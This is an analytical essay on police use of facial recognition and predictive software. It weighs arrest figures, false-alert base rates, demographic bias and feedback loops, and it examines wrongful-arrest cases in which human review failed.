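There may already be a warrant for the arrest of a man who has failed to appear in court, so police only need to find him, not predict what he will do. Essex Police compare live facial recognition to giving an officer on a busy high street pictures of 1,000 people and asking the officer to pick them out as they walk past. No officer could do this reliably for an afternoon, so the technology can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

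London has the largest figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned over three million faces, so there was roughly one arrest for every 3,000. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives totals of 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts, and lists 549 arrests of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the force and 85 for breaches of conditions. These add up to 981 rather than 962, perhaps because some people belong in two categories.

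One of the people arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, so police were probably not about to find him by ordinary means. This is less clear for many of the others. Police would have found some of them a week later, at a traffic stop or at home, and the figure of 962 arrests doesn't separate them from the people whom only a camera would have found. The officers at the vans could also have spent those hours looking for wanted people in other ways. The number of additional arrests is probably well above zero and below 962, but the London figures can't narrow it further.

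The Metropolitan Police links a fall in crime to its live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, south London, where it mounted cameras on street furniture instead of vans. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% between October 2025 and March 2026 compared with the same months a year earlier. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) uses the more careful word "coincided" and reports 173 arrests in 24 operations.

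A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened to crime without the cameras. There is also some reason to doubt that they reduced it, because they were rarely in use, judging by the force's own figures. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, or around four hours per operation. That is little more than 2% of the six months. Removing a few prolific offenders, or making others nervous, could still have reduced crime. To find out, researchers would need to compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras over the same months.

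Two evaluations that looked at crime more directly give the claim little support. University of Cambridge researchers studied Essex Police's system between January and June 2025. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says the researchers found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments. Police in South Wales ran 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020. Computer Weekly reports that the Cardiff University evaluators were "unable to quantify" any effect on crime prevention, which is different from finding that there was none.

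The Cambridge report also covers an Essex Police experiment with paid actors, which can show how many wanted people a system misses. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold the force was using. The National Physical Laboratory got 89% when it tested the same supplier's software on a standard dataset. Both studies found that conditions such as surroundings affect performance, so a wanted person's chance of being spotted may vary a great deal from street to street. Even 50% is far better than an officer with 1,000 pictures could manage. There is fairly good evidence that live facial recognition finds wanted people, but much weaker evidence that it reduces crime.

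### The same rule for everyone

Police stops in New York show why people might want a machine to apply one rule. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, officers found one on 11% of white people, 3.6% of Hispanic people and 2.5% of Black people. Much of the gap arose because officers stopped people on weaker grounds in high-crime areas, especially in public housing. But Goel and colleagues used a model to estimate that if the Black people stopped had been white and everything else had been the same, officers would have found weapons on 3.8% of them instead of 2.5%, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on less evidence.

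Making only the tenth of weapon stops that the model ranked most promising would have reduced this imbalance, lowering Black people's share of stops from 61% to 44%. In this case, a force could treat people more evenly without giving up accuracy.

The meaning of "the same rule" is less obvious. Under the points rule, officers need more signs of crime to justify a stop in areas where they had made many fruitless stops. In parts of lower Manhattan the threshold is zero, so officers carry on as before. Two people with the same bulge in their jackets can therefore be treated differently in different precincts. A single threshold for the whole city performed considerably worse. A force must choose between giving equal treatment to people who show the same signs and giving it to people whose stops are equally likely to find something. "Let the machine decide" could also mean using either the points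 rule or the full model, which, unlike the points rule, uses race as an input.

Essex Police applied a single threshold to every face, but the results still differed between groups. The Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants on the watchlist than those from other ethnic groups. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes Matt Bland, one of the study's authors, as saying that an offender passing the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. The National Physical Laboratory found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force paused its deployments after the first study, took advice on both, and concluded that it could operate fairly at its existing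 threshold.

Even if one doubts that conclusion, a machine's judgement is easier to test than an officer's. Essex could send a few hundred people past a camera, change the threshold and count the results, but nobody can adjust an officer's intuition by a set amount and repeat the test. Repeatable tests don't guarantee fairness, but they make unfairness easier to measure.

### A record made before the stop

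Software can log the data it used, the score it gave and the time, all before an officer approaches anyone. When an officer acts on a hunch, the only record is usually the account the officer writes later.

The difference mattered in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a 2013 case about stop-and-frisk. Analysts had to judge whether each stop had a sufficient reason from the boxes officers had checked on their forms. They did not accept "furtive movements" alone, but did accept it in combination with "high crime area". This method counted only 5% of stops as unreasonable, and the judge thought the true number was likely considerably higher. An officer who knows which combinations are accepted can pass such a test without good grounds for the stop. This is harder with a score that the system stored before the stop, and a court could check whether people with that score usually turned out to be armed.

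But a record is only useful to people who can see it. The facial recognition software in the Kentucky case and the Border Patrol's plate readers could both have left excellent records. The Kentucky detective left the match out of his complaint, and the Border Patrol tried to keep its plate readers out of court papers.

The New York evidence also came from officers' own forms. After earlier litigation, the police department had started working to make the forms more accurate and having supervisors review them. A force could ask officers to record their reasons before a stop when there is time, and publish the hit rates, without letting a machine choose whom to stop. The argument from record-keeping supports using software to check officers at least as strongly as using it to advise them.

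### From advice to orders

The case for letting the system direct officers assumes that they make things worse when they override a system that is more accurate than they are. This is true if they override it at random. But an officer who sees something the system missed may improve on its decision, even if the officer would do worse alone.

The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts in London in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. Under the standing order from the imaginary town of Brill, officers would have had to detain all ten. The overrides were correct in these cases, though the sample is small and the figures are the force's own.

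The order would also have caused trouble when the alert was right. Fewer than half of the 2,077 alerts ended in an arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. The software may have matched all 30 faces correctly, but a match was no reason to arrest the other 27. In Lewisham, an alert led officers to a man whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history. They still had to check what he was doing online, and found a private browsing app, which was evidence of a breach.

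Letting a machine direct arrests would do the least harm if its watchlist contained only people with valid arrest warrants. Once an officer had confirmed the person's identity, the machine's order to make the arrest would add little to the warrant. In that case, though, a court would already have decided that the person should be arrested, and the machine would only have helped to find him.

The New York study supports a different kind of order, an order to leave people alone. A police force could forbid weapon stops that the model scores below a threshold. Goel and colleagues tested their model on the kind of stop that this rule would cancel. An order to stop everyone with a high score would go well beyond their evidence, because it would include people whom no officer had found suspicious, and the records contain no outcomes for them.

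There is good evidence that a machine's advice helps police find people they already want, and promising evidence that it helps them decide which stops to drop and which calls to answer first. Neither the studies in New York, Manchester and Chicago nor the facial recognition figures compare officers who must follow a machine with officers who may ignore it. To find out whether orders work better than advice, a force would have to give the same software to two similar groups of officers, let only one group override it, and count the people wrongly detained as carefully as the arrests.

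## How often would it send officers to the wrong person?

Police in Western Australia ran a live facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near a marked van. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, but that is the share of all scanned faces that led to a false alert, or roughly the risk to someone walking past the van. About 3.1% of the alerts were incorrect.

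The force's earlier figures are similar. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that in the first three months the system scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts. Eight alerts were incorrect, which is 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. The remaining weeks added about 476,000 faces and one more error. With only nine errors in total, the true rate is uncertain, and a repeat of the whole trial could easily produce five or fifteen.

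The police commissioner said officers spoke to all nine people and arrested none, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*.

### The same camera in a different crowd

The other 283 alerts were correct, largely because many people on the watchlist happened to walk past. Suppose only two had. False alerts come from comparing everybody else with the watchlist, and that crowd would be almost the same size, so we should expect about nine false alerts again. Officers would receive about 11 alerts, and 9 would be wrong, even though the software was no worse. With the three-month figures, 8 out of 10 alerts would be wrong.

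| Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 283 | 9 | 3% |
| 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 82% |

This assumes that the system detects the two wanted people and that the crowd, lighting, watchlist and threshold stay the same. A longer watchlist would probably produce more false alerts, because each passer-by would be more likely to resemble someone on it.

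Crowds differ this much in practice. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 at the other deployments. At the trial's average error rate, one or two of the Show's alerts would be false, or perhaps a tenth. The force doesn't say how many actually were false.

The UK Home Office tried live facial recognition on an even smaller crowd, at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the trial covered about 7,500 faces, with two interventions and no incorrect alerts. The target false alert rate was 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of faces, a system that only just met the target would have produced seven or eight false alerts alongside the two interventions.

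### Predicting a rare crime

The hit rate depends on three quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate, which is the share of sought people who set off an alert, and *f* the share of everyone else who set one off. Then:

hit rate = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction is correct alerts and the bottom is all alerts, both as shares of the people examined. When few of those people are being sought, *f* almost equals the College of Policing's false alert rate. In Western Australia, *b* × *d* was 0.0205% and *f* was 0.00065%, which gives a hit rate of 97%. The force can't work out *b* and *d* separately, because nobody knows how many sought people walked past without setting off an alert.

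Suppose that a system examines the records of a million adults to predict who will commit a serious violent crime in the next year. Assume that 100 of them will (*b* = 0.01%), that the system flags 90 of those (*d* = 90%), and that it wrongly flags 1% of the others (*f* = 1%). These figures are invented, and they probably make the system look better than it would be. It would flag 90 people correctly and 9,999 wrongly, for a hit rate of 0.9%. If officers raided the home of everyone it flagged, more than 99 raids in 100 would be on people who were not going to commit such a crime.

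For half its flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one person in 11,000. Facial recognition can have a lower error rate than that because it compares two existing pictures, while a prediction of violence may depend on an argument that hasn't happened yet. A police force could get a larger share of its flags right by flagging only the people with the highest scores, as the researchers in Chicago did when they looked at the 500 people most likely to be shot, but it would then miss future offenders with lower scores.

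Forecasts of where crime will happen have the same problem. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a test of software from Geolitica (called PredPol until 2021) using 2018 data from Plainfield, New Jersey. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a police shift of just under 12 hours. The journalists counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. They left out the few boxes that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime.

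The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that less than half a percent of 23,631 predictions were correct. Of the 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. For burglary, the figure was 0.1%.

Much of this failure was unavoidable given the number of predictions. The software made 80 a day, while Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, or just over one a day. Even a perfect forecaster making 80 separate predictions a day would have been right only about 1.4% of the time. The detection rate is therefore a useful second measure, but it was also poor. The software anticipated only 34 of the 336 crimes. The test could not count unreported crimes, so some predictions marked wrong may have been right.

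Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, so by their account these errors did not send officers to anyone. A patrol car in a quiet street does much less harm than a raid. But an officer who treats being in a predicted box as a reason to suspect someone would be relying on a forecast that was almost always wrong.

### When the offender is not in the database

A retrospective search also has a base rate, which is the share of searches in which the person in the picture is in the database. When that person is not in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong, however well it ranks them, and it can return an empty list only if it requires a minimum score.

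The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the minimum score matters. The laboratory tested the software that UK forces use to search the Police National Database, which holds shared police records, including custody photographs. It recruited 401 people, photographed them in several ways, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. When the right person was among the images and no minimum score was set, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed the right person's image and counted how often a search still returned somebody.

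| Minimum score | Right person found, if present | Someone returned, if the right person is absent | Same, searches for Black women | Same, searches for white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

If the offender is in the database in only one search out of five, more than half of the searches that return anybody would return only the wrong people at a minimum score of 0.70. At a minimum of 0.85, fewer than one in a hundred would. A detective looking at a candidate can't tell which rate applies without knowing the minimum score and how often offenders are in the database.

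The test pictures were mostly of good quality, but stills from shop cameras often aren't. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so it contains many more lookalikes.

### What a score of 93% means

A similarity score measures how alike two images are, on a scale that the software's developer chose. A score of "93%" beside a photograph therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance that the person committed the crime. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable. In its test, almost a third of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a stranger with a score of 0.70 or more, so a score of 0.70 didn't mean a 70% chance of having the right person.

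To convert the score into the chance that both images show the same person, we would need to know how many other people could score as highly. With the minimum score set at 0.80, 2.7% of searches through 180,000 images returned a stranger. If strangers reach that score at the same rate per image in a database of 19 million, an average search would return about three of them, whether or not the offender was in the database. This extrapolation is rough because the real database has a different mix of people. The test group also happened to include identical twins. The software never ranked one twin above the other's own photograph, but images of the two scored as highly as two images of one person usually do.

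Even a correct identification does not prove guilt. The man in the shop's footage may be a customer who was standing near the till when someone else emptied it. An officer needs other evidence to know what he did, and several people have been arrested after false matches because nobody looked for such evidence.

### Unequal errors

The error rates in the table differ by race, sex and age. At a minimum of 0.80, searches for absent people returned a stranger 5.5% of the time when the person was Black, 4.0% when they were Asian and 0.04% when they were white. The figure for white people seems to come from about one error, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Searches for women produced more errors than searches for men, and searches for people over 41 produced very few.

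The person harmed is usually someone whose custody photograph is in the database and who looks like the person in the picture, typically someone of the same sex and ethnic group. An innocent Black woman with a custody photograph is therefore at greater risk than an innocent white man with one, provided that police search for Black women and white men equally often.

The laboratory recalculated its results using national arrest figures, in which Black women are a small minority. With no minimum score, Black women's share of the top false candidates fell from 20% to 4%. Whom the police search for can therefore have more effect on who is wrongly suggested than the algorithm's bias does. The lower share does not reduce the risk to a Black woman who closely resembles someone the police are looking for.

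Raising the minimum to 0.90 removed the false candidates for every group, but it created a different inequality. The software then found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A force that wants equal treatment has to decide which errors are most important to equalise, and a higher minimum also makes it miss some correct matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and that they succeeded in keeping the biased one.

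### How a forecast can create its own evidence

The errors described so far don't affect later predictions, but in predictive policing, errors can build up. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Suppose that software sends officers to the district with the most recorded drug crime. The officers discover and record drug crimes that they would have missed if they had been elsewhere. The software adds these records to its data, so the district looks worse the next day and gets more patrols. Nobody discovers the drug use in the next district, so it doesn't enter the data.

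Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar.

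Biased records are enough to produce that result without any loop. To simulate the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the targeted areas then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows that the loop can happen, but not how strong it is in Oakland.

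Ensign and colleagues explain why the feedback loop runs away. They imagine one officer, two districts, and an urn of red and black balls that represent the crime records. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the district assigned to its colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Say the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. A fair split would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. But suppose B already has 60% of the balls. It then gets 60% of the visits and a slightly higher chance of a crime on each visit, so its share of new balls is:

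(0.60 × 0.11) / (0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 62%

Because 62% is more than 60%, B's share of the urn tends to rise, and the same is true at any other share. In the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the officer never learns that the districts are equal.

The loop occurs only if discovered incidents enter the data and the data guides patrols. If the software uses only reported incidents, and residents report crime at the same rate wherever patrols go, there is no loop. Using both reported and discovered incidents weakens the loop. When the two count equally in the example above, the paper's formula gives B about 54% of visits, close to the fair 52%. The distortion grows as the gap between the districts' crime rates widens or as discovered incidents get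 more weight.

Ensign and colleagues correct the forecasts by discarding some discovered incidents before they enter the software. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the force drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If crime rates are equal, A and B then contribute the same share of their incidents, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The force keeps all reported incidents and doesn't need to change the software itself. In simulations with the PredPol algorithm, the corrected forecasts hovered around the true ratio, though they remained noisy. The correction may fail when reported or discovered crime doesn't track actual crime. For instance, if residents of one district don't trust the police enough to call them, discarding records can't restore the crimes that nobody reported.

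PredPol replied to Lum and Isaac that it doesn't forecast drug crimes, precisely because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a good reply for that company's product, and some field evidence supports it. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles that forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes without knowing whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's.

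Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol. More importantly, the trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it would show no difference if both were equally biased. Each of the three experiments lasted less than nine months, which may be too short to reveal a slow feedback loop. The trial makes it less likely that forecasts of reported crime quickly worsen existing disparities, but it didn't test systems that learn from stops and arrests. The Los Angeles points scheme, in which each police stop raised a person's score, worked like the urn, with people in place of districts.

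### One algorithm, every police force

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that UK forces make about 25,000 facial recognition searches of the Police National Database each month, all with the same algorithm. If a detective in Leeds is bad at telling young Black women apart, the mistakes affect the people in that detective's cases, and a colleague who looks at the same pictures may disagree. The algorithm gives the same pair of images the same score wherever it is used, so a second force that repeats the search doesn't provide a second opinion. A woman who resembles a prolific shoplifter could keep appearing as a possible match wherever the shoplifter goes.

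Officers' errors are not fully independent either, because officers share training, targets and prejudices. The New York records suggest that officers across the city stopped Black people on weaker evidence. But errors still vary between officers, so some of the mistakes get caught.

A central system is also easier to correct than the judgement of every officer in the country, because one change could help every force at once. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic differences. But someone has to find the error and act on it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the supplier of the existing algorithm had already released several newer versions, which it says are more accurate and much less biased. The Information Commissioner's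 Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before its statement of 5 December 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Compared with what?

Supporters of these systems can fairly object that we know the systems' error rates only because somebody measured them, and that hardly anyone measures officers in the same way. Police forces record only the people officers stop, so they can't calculate an officer's false alert rate, and nobody knows how often an officer who has memorised a photograph approaches the wrong person.

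Officers' own accuracy, where it has been measured, can be very low. New York's officers found a weapon in 3% of the stops they made to look for one, while 97% of the alerts in Western Australia pointed to the right person. The comparison isn't fair, since recognising a face is easier than guessing what is under a coat, but it shows that a 3% error rate among alerts is low by the standards of police work. Plainfield's results are hard to judge because they have no human benchmark. The town's officers weren't asked to fill in 80 boxes a day themselves, and they might have done no better. In the Los Angeles trial, which had a human benchmark, Brantingham and colleagues report that the algorithm predicted twice as much crime as the analysts did.

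A high error rate is not enough to rule a system out if officers doing the same job are wrong more often. The comparison should also cover the number of people wrongly stopped, because software can examine far more people than officers can. If officers make 100 stops a month and half are mistaken, they wrongly stop 50 people. If a system leads to 1,000 stops a month and a tenth are mistaken, 100 people are wrongly stopped.

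## If the system only advises, does the officer still decide?

Governments usually answer worries about false alerts by promising that a human will make the final decision. If officers catch the system's mistakes before they detain anyone, even a fairly inaccurate system can be safe to use. Police using live facial recognition in London and Western Australia counted 19 false alerts between them and arrested none of the people involved. But detectives elsewhere have reviewed a wrong match, agreed with it, and had the person jailed for months.

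A human check can fail in at least three ways. Officers may accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias. They may follow the machine only when its output fits what they already believe, which is called selective adherence. They may also doubt the output but follow it anyway, perhaps because they have an arrest target, have too little time, or fear being blamed if they ignore an alert that turns out to be right.

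Suppose Officer Hale, at her bus station, gets an alert for a man who only looks like the robber. If she has automation bias, she trusts the software's match and stops looking for differences. If she is adhering selectively, she accepts the match because the man is young and she already thought he was up to something, though she would have checked carefully if the alert had picked out a well-dressed pensioner. If she is under pressure, she may detain him even if she is fairly sure he is the wrong man, because her force suspended the last officer who let someone go.

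The man is handcuffed in each case, but the remedies differ. Training about the software's errors might help with automation bias, but it would do little for officers under pressure, such as the team in Woodburn, who had an arrest target.

### Robert Dillon and the witness

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped him sue, describes the lawsuit's account in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Police put his photograph in a line-up, a restaurant employee picked it out, and a court issued a warrant.

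The witness's choice depended on the match, so the two are not independent evidence. In an ordinary line-up, the police might suspect a man because someone saw his car nearby. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the offender than the others in the line-up do. Facial recognition software, however, selects people because they look like the offender. The Florida system holds about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. An innocent man whom the software picks out of those 40 million pictures is likely to resemble the offender much more closely than the others in the line-up do. A witness who then chooses him has mostly confirmed a resemblance the police already knew about.

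A federal court in Michigan made the same point in 2025, in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest by Detroit police after a false match. Yu and Wessler, who both work for the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed a line-up of this kind. Even someone who knows the suspect can wrongly confirm a match. According to the ACLU (2026), Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a facial recognition result in 2022. The officer did so, then retracted the confirmation too late to prevent the arrest.

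The Jacksonville Beach police also had evidence pointing away from Dillon. According to the lawsuit, a McDonald's employee had said that the suspect was a "regular", which is unlikely for someone who lived five hours away. Dillon had told police he had never been to the city. A search of number-plate records had found no sign of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime. The search doesn't prove much, since he could have travelled in another car, but police rely on the same surveillance system when it places someone near a crime. The ACLU alleges that the police told the court none of this.

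Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Dillon's criminal record no longer shows the arrest. That doesn't settle whether the police broke the law, and the account of what they concealed is still the plaintiff's. If that account is accurate, the police used the output that fitted their case and omitted the rest. The judge who issued the warrant was supposed to be a second human check, but a judge can weigh only the evidence police include in the application.

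### Kimberlee Williams and the doubt that disappeared

In December 2019, someone impersonated a customer at a SunTrust bank branch in Potomac, Maryland, and withdrew cash from the customer's account. The bank's investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

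The ACLU reconstructed what happened next in a letter to the Montgomery County police, attaching emails and court papers. The bank had told the police in a memo that facial recognition software had suggested Williams and that a comparison of photographs had then identified her. The memo left out who ran the search, which picture they used, and how many other candidates the software returned. One detective, Brandon Mengedoht, emailed colleagues in April 2020 that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that he would need "a separate verification".

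The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried out the verification. A different detective, Michael Adami, signed the application for charges, which said that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" and did not mention facial recognition. Adami had compared the surveillance pictures with Williams's arrest photographs and concluded that they showed the same woman. He also noted that police in Oklahoma had arrested her in 2017 for writing bad cheques.

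The bad cheques probably made Williams a more believable suspect. She had also served about two years in prison after pleading guilty in 2010 over bogus cheques, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial-recognition software sent her to jail for months*. Past cheque fraud makes someone slightly more likely to have committed bank fraud, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost everyone that a search of police photographs can return has an arrest record. Many of these records will seem to fit the crime, especially if the detective looks for a connection after the software has supplied the name.

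The evidence against the match was in the same file. Williams's criminal record showed a job in Oklahoma and earlier addresses in Ohio and Colorado, but no contact with Maryland. Her Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma that December. Yu and Wessler add that one of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the accounts, and that no one investigated the name.

Two neighbouring counties charged her as well. Their police knew even less about where the name had come from, because the bank investigator told them only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. All three counties' charges came from one search by an unknown person, though to an outsider they would look like three separate reasons to think she was guilty.

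Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrant in June 2021, when Williams was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. She spent six months in jail in two states before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges. The ACLU accepts that it is too late to sue for malicious prosecution. Williams has not sued, so no court has tested the ACLU's account, but its quotations from the memo, the email and the application come from documents it attached.

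Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Mengedoht doubted the output, as the safeguard requires. His doubt had no effect because the case could go ahead without the verification, and the court application presented the name as the bank's own work. The Kentucky detective who accepted the match to Alain Vizcay Osorio had also left the software out of his complaint.

### Angela Lipps and the two police departments

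In April and May 2025, a woman with fake identity cards stole money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo police ran the photograph from a fake card through software from Clearview AI, a company that searches pictures collected from the internet. The software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo, where detectives "assumed wrongly", their chief Dave Zibolski later said, that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures. The detectives therefore believed they had a match for the thief, when they had one only for the photograph on a fake card. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) quotes Zibolski explaining that such a photograph need not show the person using the card.

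Fargo detective Lucas Heck sought a nationwide warrant for Lipps, and officers arrested her on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee before her extradition to North Dakota, though part of that time was also for unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Her lawyer then produced bank records supporting her claim that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges just before Christmas, but "without prejudice" (The Jerusalem Post), meaning they could bring them again.

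Much of the rest is still in dispute. In September, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported that Lipps had filed a federal lawsuit. She wants $10 million and says her face, build and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the bank footage. The table lists her other claims alongside what the city or its police have said.

| Question | Lipps's complaint | Fargo's position |
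|---|---|---|
| Which picture did West Fargo search with? | The photograph on the fake card | The same, but detectives assumed the search included the surveillance pictures |
| Did detectives rely only on the match? | Yes, they had no corroboration | No, they also used other investigative methods |
| Did Heck present the match as a positive identification? | Yes | Denied |
| Did Fargo have rules and training on facial recognition? | Its policies and training were at fault | It had no written policy and gave no in-house training |
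| Did anyone violate her rights? | Yes | Denied |

Most of the city's answers come from Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Zibolski's interim successor told A&E Crime + Investigation that the initial investigation "could have been more complete". On 2 December 2026, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* reported that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

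West Fargo detectives had the same lead and were investigating a theft of their own, but they didn't charge Lipps, so the output did not settle the outcome by itself. The department says they "did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest". The complaint claims that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and declined to issue a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

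The two departments also had different rules. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports the complaint's claim that West Fargo's policy forbids officers to rely solely on a facial recognition result. Fargo had no policy. West Fargo's detectives had also run the search themselves, so they could know which picture they had used. We can't tell from one case whether the policy, that knowledge, or neither made the difference.

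### When the match is right and the arrest is wrong

Officers are usually advised to compare the two pictures carefully, but this doesn't help if the picture isn't of the offender. The thief in Fargo may have put a photograph of Lipps on the fake card, in which case the software was correct and Lipps was innocent. Nobody has established that this happened, but something very similar did happen in Jacksonville.

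Biometric Update reports that an undercover officer there was messaging a man on a dating app who believed he was talking to a 13-year-old girl. The man sent two photographs copied from a stranger's Facebook page. Police ran them through the Florida system, got the stranger's name, and arrested him. Comparing the faces more carefully would not have prevented the mistake, because the photographs really were of the stranger. Police needed to find out who controlled the account.

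The value of a human check therefore depends on what the officer checks. An officer who only judges whether two faces match is repeating the software's comparison and may add little to it. But an officer can often find out whether the person could have been at the bank that day by calling an employer or requesting bank records. In the Dillon, Lipps and Williams cases, the most useful evidence was about where the person lived and had been.

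### What the count of known cases can show

Yu and Wessler's list of people wrongfully arrested in the United States after false matches had 14 names in April 2026. The ACLU gave the number as 15 in June. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put it at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

The list is good evidence that the human check can fail badly, and in similar ways in different places. Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. A detective could notice these differences without knowing anything about algorithms. In the New Jersey case of Nijeer Parks, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results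 that would have pointed to someone else. These cases look like automation bias, although an overworked or careless detective might make the same mistakes with a tip from a member of the public.

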